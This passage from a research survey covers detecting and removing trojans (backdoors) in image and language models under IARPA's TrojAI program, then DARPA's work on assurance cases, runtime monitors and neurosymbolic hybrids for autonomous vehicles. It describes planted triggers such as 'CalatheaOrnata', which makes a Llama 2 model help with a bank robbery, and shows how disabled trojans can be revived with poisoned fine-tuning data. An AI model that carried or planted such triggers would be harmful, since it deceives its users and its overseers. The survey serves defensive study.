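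The researchers then tried to create trigger-like patches for the image classifiers of September 2022. They optimized patches of several sizes, on the traffic sign or in the background, to make each model misread many images in the same way. The most relevant patches covered 5 to 15 percent of the sign, like the program's own polygon triggers. They ran each attack five times per model from different starting points.

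In trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the attacker's trigger. Of the small patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time and targeted a kind of sign the planted trigger also affected, 73 percent produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. With the rediscovered triggers removed, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers worked nearly 100 percent of the time.

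The researchers concluded that planted triggers were a different class of attack and that natural trojans did not seem to have distorted the program's scores. The two differed clearly in the models they tested, but only one of that round's 108 clean models was a candidate, so the experiment could not explain the false alarms in rounds that had many. A buyer also has to judge a reconstructed trigger, which may work much less well than the original, as ODSCAN's reconstructions often did.

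### Weaknesses an opponent could exploit

A natural trojan does not have to be a patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts satellite images by type of facility. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a soccer field there.

The laboratory's researchers developed a test for such weaknesses. It takes one kind of facility and compares the model's error rate when some feature is present and when it is absent. If *m* of *n* images with the feature produce errors, and *m′* of *n′* images without it do, the score is

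*S* = (*p* − *p′*)/√[*p\**(1 − *p\**)(1/*n* + 1/*n′*)],

where *p* = *m*/*n*, *p′* = *m′*/*n′* and *p\** is the error rate for all the images together. Suppose a model misclassifies 30 of 100 bases with soccer fields and 10 of 100 without. The overall error rate is 0.2, and *S* is 0.2/0.057, or about 3.5. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance. The denominator makes the score smaller when there are few images.

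The method was tested on a vision transformer trained on a public collection of more than a million satellite images. The model identified the type of facility correctly 67 percent of the time. The features were each image's location, cloud cover, month and hour. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning had a score of −14.3, so the model's error rate was very different in that hour.

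The researchers searched many time windows and reported the one with the largest score. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, but a value of 14 is far too large for that to explain. A more serious problem is that the hour may not be the cause. Pictures taken at a certain time may come from particular places or satellites, and the method assumes that such features are independent. The researchers did not run any trojan detectors on this model, so they did not test whether weaknesses of this kind lead to false alarms.

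### Natural trojans in language models

A language model could acquire a natural trojan by learning that a certain phrase usually comes before hostile text. TrojAI did not measure how often this happens. The final report's chapter on natural trojans in language models covers only planted trojans, as a step toward understanding natural ones.

The researchers examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes the next. One of their models, a version of Llama 2, gave harmful answers when a prompt ended with the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata". When asked for help robbing a bank, it agreed only if the prompt ended with this trigger. The trigger received more attention than most of the other words.

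They also compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two versions trained to give condescending replies, one when a prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, attention to the word was highest in the model trained to respond to it. This confirms that the models were using their triggers. But the researchers knew which words to look at, and Llama 2 also had high attention to ordinary punctuation and to the labels that mark each speaker's turn. High attention to a word therefore does not show that it is a trigger, natural or planted.

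### Probes trained on known triggers

TrojAI's researchers also used linear probes to look for triggers. A probe learns from examples with and without the trigger which weighted sum of the model's internal values tells them apart. The best probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The score was 0.998 when the model's response came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the trigger was at a random place in the prompt. One possible reason is that the trace of the trigger becomes harder to separate from the effects of the words that follow it.

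These scores are not comparable with those from the detection rounds. The person training the probe knows that the model has a trojan and can produce as many triggered examples as needed. The probe only has to recognize the trigger in new prompts. In the detection rounds, a detector received an unfamiliar model and had to decide whether it had a trojan, without any triggered inputs for that model.

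A probe could still help someone who has found a trigger and wants to block it, especially if the attacker can vary the wording. An ordinary text search would be enough for an exact phrase. A buyer who has not found a trigger has no examples to train a probe on, and could use one only if a probe trained on one trojan also detects others.

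## Removing a trojan from a model

The safest response to a suspected trojan is to discard the model, but training a replacement is often too expensive, and a buyer with little data may be unable to replace even a small model. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier from scratch on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data and it reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent using all the data. When they instead used about a tenth of the data to repair a trojaned model, its accuracy was 91 percent.

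IARPA added trojan removal to the TrojAI program so that organizations could still use a model that someone had altered. A buyer can also repair every model without first testing it for trojans. There are proofs that removal can succeed where detection fails, but they cover much simpler problems than TrojAI's.

### Scoring a repair

In the repair rounds, NIST gave each team's software a set of models without revealing which had trojans. The software could only change the weights in one track, but could also screen or alter the inputs in the other. NIST then tested the results on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger.

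The score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of attack success removed by the share of ordinary accuracy kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works. Suppose a repair cuts ASR from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. The repair has removed 80 percent of the attack's success and kept 90 percent of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

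A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the first fraction is set to 1. Software that changes nothing therefore scores 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one. If half the models are clean, it averages 0.5, so a useful repair method has to score well above that.

### Screening each input

SRI's PSMA (Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis) leaves the model's weights alone and checks each image as it arrives:

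1. Run the model on up to 300 reference images and record its internal activity.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Give both records to a second network, which judges whether the new image contains a trigger.
4. If it does, refuse to answer.

In another version, the second network replaces the suspicious activity with corrected activity that should lead to the right answer. SRI trained these networks on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per classifier. The table shows PSMA's results in the June 2024 image repair round, as reported by Reese and colleagues.

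| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The other columns support 0.94. If half the models were clean and the original models were nearly perfect, the fidelity would be (0.93 × 0.96 + 0.98)/2, or 0.94, and the same calculation reproduces the other two scores. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, was hardly better than doing nothing, mainly because it damaged clean models so much.

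PSMA needs suitable reference images. In a separate test on the September 2022 image classifiers, attack success after correction was 18 percent with references from the right domain and 29 percent with references from other domains. Including five triggered images among the 300 raised the success rate to 26 percent. Training PSMA also requires many models with known trojans. PSMA leaves the trojan in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the added network is unprotected.

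### Blurring the trigger

Boston University's team tried to clean the inputs instead. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, which weakens fine detail. Suppose a trigger is a line one pixel wide, with a brightness of 200 on a background of 100. If each pixel keeps half its own value and adds a quarter of the value of the neighbor on each side, the line's brightness falls to 150, which halves the contrast that the trojan relies on.

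The team also tried splitting the image into coarse and fine patterns, discarding the finest and adding the rest back together. Both methods depend on the trigger consisting of fine detail. A slight blur would not change the middle of a large single-color patch.

### Making the model forget

SEAM (selective amnesia), from Indiana University Bloomington, changes the weights and does not require knowing the trigger. It has two stages:

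1. Take a few clean examples, give each a random wrong label and train the model on them until its accuracy collapses. With ten classes, the cutoff is 20 percent.
2. Train the model on clean examples with the correct labels until its accuracy recovers.

The first stage disrupts both the ordinary task and the trojan. The second stage restores only the ordinary task, because the clean examples contain no trigger. The model recovers quickly because the wrong labels mostly change the layers near the output, while the earlier layers can still pick out useful features.

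Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on the trojaned models from TrojAI's rounds of December 2020 to May 2021, using about 0.1 percent as much data as the original training. SEAM took less than a minute per model, and its average fidelity was between 88 and 93 percent in each round. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that matter little on clean data and then retrains the model, scored between 63 and 73 percent. These figures use an older definition of fidelity, the accuracy after repair minus the remaining attack success, all divided by the original accuracy. By that definition, the earlier example would score 0.69 instead of 0.72.

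SEAM was less effective when the trojan was closely tied to the ordinary task. One attack, which trains the model to process triggered and clean images in similar ways, still succeeded about 22 percent of the time after repair. Natural trojans were even harder to remove, with success rates falling from between 72 and 85 percent to between 43 and 60 percent, perhaps because the model relearned the same shortcut from the recovery examples.

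### Resetting the last layer

ETF-FT, from the University of California San Diego, is based on a regularity in the last layer of image classifiers. Each class has a row of weights that can be pictured as an arrow. With long training, the arrows tend toward equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, which for three classes means 120 degrees. A trojan disturbs this symmetry because the model has to be able to assign images of every kind to one class.

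The method replaces the last layer's weights with a randomly oriented, perfectly symmetric set of vectors and freezes them. It then trains the other layers on clean data, so they adapt to a last layer that is no longer biased toward the attacker's target class.

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), Gu, Javidi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using clean data equal to 5 percent of the training set. The table shows some of their results, with fidelity calculated by TrojAI's formula. The attacker designs the tailored trigger to activate particular neurons.

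| Network | Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Patch | 95.1% → 2.9% | 89.0% → 91.8% | 1.00 |
| ResNet | Gray, blurry filter | 100% → 14.9% | 93.7% → 85.4% | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer | Patch | 87.1% → 1.2% | 95.4% → 92.0% | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer | Tailored | 100% → 10.8% | 96.7% → 95.3% | 0.88 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the tailored trigger still worked every time in the vision transformer. ETF-FT was less reliable against the filter, and its results varied widely from run to run. The transformer also lost more accuracy under ETF-FT when clean data was scarce. With 1 percent of the data instead of 5 percent, the patch-trojaned transformer's accuracy fell to 87.6 percent.

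### The language-model round

Repair was much less successful on language models. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes a test set of 21 models, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The trojans had success rates of around 50, 80 or 95 percent. Teams had only one clean and one trojaned model to practice on, and their software had an hour to repair each test model without access to the test prompts. Fidelity was based on the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, instead of accuracy.

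The highest fidelity score on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. An entry called trojai-example, which is also the name of NIST's sample code, scored 0.45. The leaderboard's averages are consistent with a test set of 12 trojaned and 9 clean models. On such a set, returning every model unchanged would score 9/21, or 0.43. The best entry therefore removed only about a sixth of the attack success, and the trojans still worked 66 percent of the time on average after its repairs.

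Another entry cut attack success to 41 percent, but the repaired models averaged only 0.25 on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The trojan was weaker largely because the repair had broken the models, and the entry's fidelity of 0.30 was lower than the score for leaving the models unchanged.

Tele-LoRA, one of SRI's methods for language models, learns from models with known trojans to predict a small set of weight changes from a model's activity on harmless sentences. It avoids the memory-intensive calculations of ordinary fine-tuning. But most of the evidence Reese and colleagues give for it is about resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

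### What repair costs a clean model

A buyer who repairs every model will mostly repair clean ones. If 2 percent have trojans, that is 49 clean models for each trojaned one. Repair with SEAM lowered the accuracy of four clean CIFAR-10 classifiers by about one percentage point on average.

Other methods can lower accuracy more. Researchers usually measure this loss by comparing a trojaned model's accuracy before and after repair, which is misleading. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) also repaired a "twin" of each model, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to give it a working trojan. Seven of the eight repair methods they tested lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it.

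They also found that some apparent gains in accuracy did not come from removing a trojan. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, the training schedule never lowers the learning rate, so the trojaned models start out less accurate than they should be, and fine-tuning then improves them. With one of these attacks, repair raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points once the researchers corrected the schedule.

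Extra training may also explain why ETF-FT appeared to improve the ResNet with the patch trigger, because ordinary fine-tuning raised that network's accuracy almost as much, to 91.6 percent.

### A disabled trojan can come back

Only someone who knows the attacker's trigger can measure attack success. A buyer who has only a reconstructed trigger may find that it stops working after the repair, even though the original still works.

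Attack success rate can also be too narrow a measure. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor ...*, criticizes tests that look for one exact reply. If a trojan makes a model answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", such a test counts the trojan as removed even if the model only changes "I am" to "We are".

Much of a trojan may remain in the weights even when its trigger no longer works. Zhu and colleagues say SEAM disables a trojan rather than completely removing it, because the early layers change little. They found that an attacker could revive the trojan by adding examples with the trigger to later fine-tuning data, but only if these examples made up more than 4 percent of the data.

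Some repairs are easier to undo than others. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained a repaired model, which handles both images and text, on a few poisoned examples. After pruning-based repairs, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. Training on poisoned examples could also give a clean model a new trojan, so this result alone does not prove that the old one survived. But attack success rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair method, which suggests that pruning had left part of the original trojan in place.

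*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports similar tests on image models. One existing method resisted attempts to revive some conventional trojans, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

### Newer methods for language models

Removal is easier once someone has found the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average internal activity with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction associated with the trojan, and their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything along that direction.

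The researchers found that the trojan's direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply deleting it makes the model more willing to help with them. NEEDLE avoids this, as an example with two numbers shows. Suppose the trojan's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a layer produces (2, 1). The amount along the trojan's direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting twice that direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the amount along it to zero but also reduces the refusal part from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE changes only the second number, which gives (2, −1.5). The amount along the trojan's direction is again zero, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal part is still 2.

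In a real model, NEEDLE protects four refusal directions in each layer it edits. Of the methods Kim and colleagues compared, it had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the model's ordinary answers the least. For trojans that insert malicious code, the attack success rate was 0 percent. TrojAI's fidelity measure could miss a side effect on refusals, because such an effect would not necessarily lower an MMLU score.

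When the trigger is unknown, a defender can plant a second trojan with a known trigger and train the model to ignore that trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this because different triggers for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, so removing one trojan may disable the other. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the same effect in models with eight trojans by removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others.

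*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this approach on language models that act as agents. Planting the second trojan erased about 56 percent of the original trojans, and training it out removed almost all the others. In another test, the researchers gave models up to four trojans each and removed one they knew about, which also removed 52 of the other 60.

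The approach failed on a model that retrieves documents for a search system. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the defenders planted their own trojan, which worked every time, and then trained it out, after which it never worked. The attacker's trojan survived. Confirming that the known trojan is gone therefore doesn't show whether the unknown one is gone too.

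## Assured Autonomy and ANSR: evidence from autonomous vehicles

GARD and TrojAI mostly tested models by themselves. In a vehicle, a model works alongside sensors, a steering controller and brakes, so the vehicle can stay safe even when the model makes a mistake. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which called for proposals in 2017, looked for ways to show that a whole vehicle is safe even though one of its parts learned its behavior from data. ANSR, which followed in 2022, tried to change the learned part.

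### An assurance case for a taxiing aircraft

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use. Several of the program's teams worked on the same example, an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the plane's distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the centerline. A conventional controller then converts these two estimates into steering commands.

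Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe part of a safety case for such an aircraft. Their illustrative target is at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Testing alone could hardly prove this. Even without a single accident, it would take about three million operations to be 95 percent confident of meeting the target. The case therefore breaks the accident down into steps, with safeguards along the way. With invented numbers, a simple version might look like this:

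- Claim: the aircraft leaves the side of the runway at most once per million taxi operations.
- Argument: the network makes a dangerous error in one operation in 1,000. A monitor notices and hands control to a backup in 99 percent of these cases. In the rest, emergency braking stops the plane in time 90 percent of the time. The overall risk is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million.
- Evidence: simulated and real taxi runs, tests with deliberately faulty networks, and brake tests.
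- Assumptions: conditions in service resemble those in the tests, and the safeguards fail independently.

The assumption about conditions is the most likely to fail. If fog makes the network err in one operation in 50, the risk rises to one in 50,000. If the monitor uses the same camera and fails in the fog too, the brakes are the only safeguard left, and the risk is one in 500.

An assurance case can also go out of date. In Denney and Pai's example, operators want planes to clear the runway faster, so they let the camera network keep control longer before the backup takes over. No accident follows, and nobody notices that the risk has risen. Denney and Pai propose counting events such as failed handovers while the aircraft is in service, then using the counts to recalculate the risk.

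### Finding failures before use

Boeing built an experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, for Assured Autonomy. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it in a flight simulator (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Each run lasted 30 seconds, with a random time of day, weather and starting position up to 8 meters from the centerline. To pass, the plane had to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

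The original network passed barely half of about 4,000 runs. The researchers then retrained it on several sets of simulated images.

| Network | Passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

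The original network did badly in dim early-morning light and at an intersection where another runway interrupted the markings. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the plane's shadow, which moved across the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared.

They also repeated the failed runs using the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates, and every run passed. The network, rather than the controller, had therefore caused all the failures.

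Retraining sometimes lowered the pass rate. The network that had passed 82 percent of runs passed only 73 percent after further training with extra images of the runway crossing. The same number of extra images from ordinary conditions raised the rate to 85 percent. Fremont and colleagues concluded that even the best network's 14 percent failure rate was clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

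Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, while simulation finds only the failures that occur in its runs. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Once a solver fixes which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and the solver can check whether any input leads to a forbidden output. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero neurons. Verification tools rule out most of these without checking each one, but the computation required still grows quickly with network size.

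In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace reported one such check on a Boeing network for avoiding mid-air collisions. The tool confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

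Networks that process images are much harder to verify. They are larger, and nobody can write a formula that picks out all the images of a runway centerline. The usual check on aviation software, measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, doesn't help either. It is meant to find untested code that might do something unintended, but a neural network does nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so a few tests exercise all its code without revealing how it will treat other images. In 2023, Cofer thought that networks with a few numerical inputs could meet even the highest assurance levels in aviation, but that complex image networks could not yet.

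### Monitors and a backup

Since no one could fully verify the camera-based neural network, the Collins team surrounded it with parts they could verify. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the taxiing plane's distance from the centerline without the neural network. One uses GPS, one finds the line with conventional image processing, and one adds up the plane's measured accelerations. Software selects the most reliable estimate, and if the plane is drifting too far, it slows or stops the plane. Slowing down gives the network time to recover and avoids some unnecessary stops.

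The team used a formal specification to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues these orders, along with a proof that the software was correct. They tested the whole system at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images, and the monitors intervened to keep the plane safe.

Cofer also raised the main difficulty with this approach: the monitors and the backup have to be easier to verify than the network. This is feasible on a runway, where GPS provides an independent position and stopping is usually safe. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, and a drone can't use GPS to determine whether the person below is a soldier or a civilian.

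In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai built a monitor that estimates the probability that the plane is within 2 meters of the centerline, now and over the next two seconds. It combines the camera image with the network's estimates and a check for unusual images. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30 percent, the monitor treats the safety claim as false, and the plane can then slow down or stop.

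The table shows its results in two simulated tests that used a taxiing network trained in clear weather. A violation is a moment when the plane was actually more than 2 meters from the line.

| Conditions | Violations the network recognized | Violations the monitor recognized | Safe moments the monitor wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 2% |

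Under clouds, the network detected almost none of its own errors. The monitor compensated for this but raised many false alarms. In three tests with a differently trained network, the monitor recognized every violation and raised no false alarms. However, the monitor had learned from about 37,000 simulated images taken in conditions similar to those in the network's training images. Unlike a GPS monitor, it could therefore share some of the network's weaknesses.

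### Tests on real vehicles

The program also tested its tools on real vehicles, as described in DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). On a small Boeing test aircraft, the software detected an obstacle on the runway and steered around it, and it stopped the plane when something obscured the camera. HRL Laboratories and the Army tested a military off-road vehicle whose software used laser measurements to distinguish the ground from obstacles. HRL had proved some mathematical properties of this software beforehand. Northrop Grumman, with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, tested an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map.

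DARPA gave no failure rates or numbers of trials. The demonstrations are evidence that the tools can run on working vehicles in real time, but an assurance case also requires evidence of how often the tools fail. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

In a later demonstration of collision avoidance, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The Collins software predicted where both aircraft would go and chose between the two plans. The team also tested a deliberately defective network.

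### Why DARPA turned to hybrids

A backup can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from finishing its job. For example, a reconnaissance drone that switches to its backup whenever the light changes will collect little information. DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), gave this as one reason for a new program. Another reason was that engineers could repair a faulty network only by retraining it, with no guarantee that the fault would go away, as happened with TaxiNet at the runway crossing.

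Explicit rules are easier to assure, but they work poorly in the real world. DARPA's example was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge. It contained tens of millions of rules but was still inadequate for many real tasks.

A neurosymbolic system uses a neural network for perception and rules for reasoning. In DeepProbLog, an existing system of this kind, a network can learn to read handwritten digits from training data that gives only the sum of each pair. Suppose the network assigns the first digit a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 6. The rules of addition, which the network does not have to learn, then give a sum of 8 a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If the correct sum is 8, training adjusts the network to raise that probability, which makes it more likely to read the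 digits as a 3 and a 5.

In its ANSR call, DARPA asked for a closer combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. During training, the system would alternate between adjusting the network and searching for equations or short programs that reproduce the data. In use, the two parts would correct each other repeatedly until their results matched. For example, if a drone's network reported the same truck in two places 200 meters apart within one second, a rule about how fast trucks can move would prompt a new estimate. DARPA cited earlier work in which symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced. In several cases, accuracy was 30 to 40 percent above the baseline.

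### ANSR's mission and targets

The call defined a trustworthy system as one that withstands attacks and realistic changes in its surroundings, has an assurance framework that uses several kinds of evidence to assess safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to some specification.

The test mission was reconnaissance in a crowded city. A person would choose the area, and the system would explore it alone and map friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles, along with safe and dangerous routes. It would also carry an "effects payload", a term that can include weapons. A human would supervise the payload's use.

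DARPA planned three phases:

1. For 18 months, teams would develop the parts separately in simulation. The tests of safe maneuvering would assume perfect perception, and the tests of recognizing activities would assume that a person was steering.
2. For 15 months, they would join the parts into a complete system.
3. For another 15 months, they would test it in live exercises at military sites and get feedback from soldiers.

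The targets were a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance loss of less than 5 percent when testers changed the scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles moved. DARPA expected existing systems to recognize objects with about 60 percent accuracy. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60 percent, so for object recognition the first target makes sense only as a tenfold cut in errors, from about 40 percent to about 4 percent.

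DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the ANSR teams. SRI International, Vanderbilt, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace would develop hybrid algorithms and ways of assuring them. The University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida, Monash University and Carnegie Mellon University would work only on algorithms. Systems & Technology Research would build the demonstrations, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would test the results. Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Collins had also worked on Assured Autonomy.

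DARPA's announcements give ANSR's plans and targets but no results measured against those targets. ANSR money supported research for *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), a contest between tools that try to prove properties of neural networks. Such tools could help to assure the neural part of a hybrid, but their results provide little evidence about whether hybrids outperform ordinary networks.

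Under the call's schedule, the program would run for 48 months, from January 2023 to January 2027. In *Intelligent Partnership in War* (Forecast International, 2025), the analyst Vincent Carchidi lists budgets of $9.6 million, $14 million and $19 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, followed by $4 million for 2026. He attributes the drop partly to a budget reorganization and probably also to the program being nearly complete.

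### When the network misreads the scene

The main objection to this approach is that a proof about the rules holds only if the network interprets the scene correctly. If DeepProbLog is adding 3 and 5 and its network classifies the 3 as an 8, the rules will correctly add 8 and 5 but return 13 instead of 8. TaxiNet had the same problem, since its controller steered well whenever it had the plane's true position. ANSR postponed the issue in its first phase by testing maneuvers with perfect perception.

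One reply is that a proof can show how accurate the network has to be. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet. The analysis allows the network's estimates to be anything, then works out which estimates would keep the plane safe. Suppose such an analysis proved that the plane stays on the runway as long as the network's error never exceeds one meter. Instead of asking whether the plane is safe for every possible image, engineers could measure how often the error exceeds one meter, and a monitor could watch for such errors in service. But the measurement depends on the test images, so it still relies on the assurance case's assumption about conditions.

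Rules can also catch some perception errors, as in the example of the truck that moves too fast, but only when the error conflicts with information the system already has. If the network misclassifies a parked truck as a parked bus, rules based on physics won't catch the error, because a parked bus is physically plausible. Hybrids can therefore reduce the risk from misreading a scene, but a proof about the rules cannot bound the risk that remains.

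### Large learned models

DARPA's call for ANSR proposals, written in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, described the trend toward ever larger models as unsustainable because they need so much data and computing power, and as a poor fit for the military, which often lacks both. Companies have nevertheless kept building larger models, and these have become far more capable and general than DARPA's argument suggested. Forecast International reports that the Defense Department itself gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, followed by equivalent contracts for Anthropic, Google and xAI. By comparison, ANSR's budgets for all four years total less than $47 million.

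This weakens the case for using hybrids to improve performance. It has less effect on the case for using them to provide assurance, because a larger network is harder to verify and its designers still can't point to the part that implements a given requirement. The two approaches can also be combined. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*, from SRI, describes TrinityNS, SRI's $5.4 million ANSR project, which joins large general-purpose models to logic programming.

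Large models also create new problems for assurance cases when they act as agents that plan and carry out tasks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions of conventional testing that such agents challenge, including that testers can specify the system's inputs and range of behavior, that the system behaves the same way when they repeat a test, and that its objectives stay fixed. TaxiNet was much simpler, since it took in one kind of image and output two numbers.

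### CLARA

DARPA has returned to the idea of combining learning and reasoning in CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). DARPA's *CLARA Amendment 1* (2026) set target dates of 16 June 2026 for choosing the teams and 22 June for starting work. The schedule has a 15-month phase followed by a nine-month one.

While ANSR centered on one reconnaissance mission, CLARA is meant to provide a general method for building large systems out of many learned and rule-based parts. Benjamin Grosof, the program manager, criticizes the usual practice of adding a few specialized reasoning tools to a system made mostly of learned models. CLARA aims instead to build logic into the learned parts themselves (Grosof, 2026, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*).

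DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans" and bases it on automated logical proofs. This is narrower than an assurance case, which must also cover sensors, brakes and operating conditions. A proof shows that an answer follows from the system's premises, which may be wrong. CLARA therefore requires its systems to make no more errors than the best existing ones, in addition to being fully verifiable.

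The systems must also reason fast enough to be useful, which is difficult when they have to handle uncertainty. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements that could each be true or false. Listing a probability for every combination would take 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers are enough. This reduction is valid only if the groups are independent. If fog affects several sensors at once, a system that treats their errors as unrelated will be too confident.

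One military use Grosof has in mind is choosing targets, with a built-in rule against attacking anything too close to a school bus. A proof could guarantee that the system always applies this rule to the objects it has identified, but the system would still have to recognize the bus.

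## The AI Cyber Challenge: a contest in finding and repairing software flaws

The programs described so far tested AI systems, but the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) used them as tools. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair flaws in other software without human help, and the judges scored the flaws found and the repairs. None of the six objectives in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) concerns the safety of the AI itself, so a language model with a hidden trojan could have won if nothing triggered the trojan during the contest. The results still show how often AI systems make mistakes when nobody can step in to correct them.

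DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, joined in March 2024 because of attacks on hospitals' computers. It committed $20 million to prizes and to putting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, but with simplified programs on an artificial computer design. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by the winner, Team Atlanta, explains that AIxCC used real open-source software and required finalists to publish their systems.

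The most detailed account of the final is a study by Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, two other finalist teams and Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest. Outsiders have had little chance to check the study, because AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still listed the contest data as "coming soon" in March 2026.

### How the final worked

Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Each installed its system on rented cloud computers, with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers then cut off the teams' access, and the systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. A crash that an engineer could normally fix in minutes could therefore end a team's contest. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's repair software, also points out this risk.

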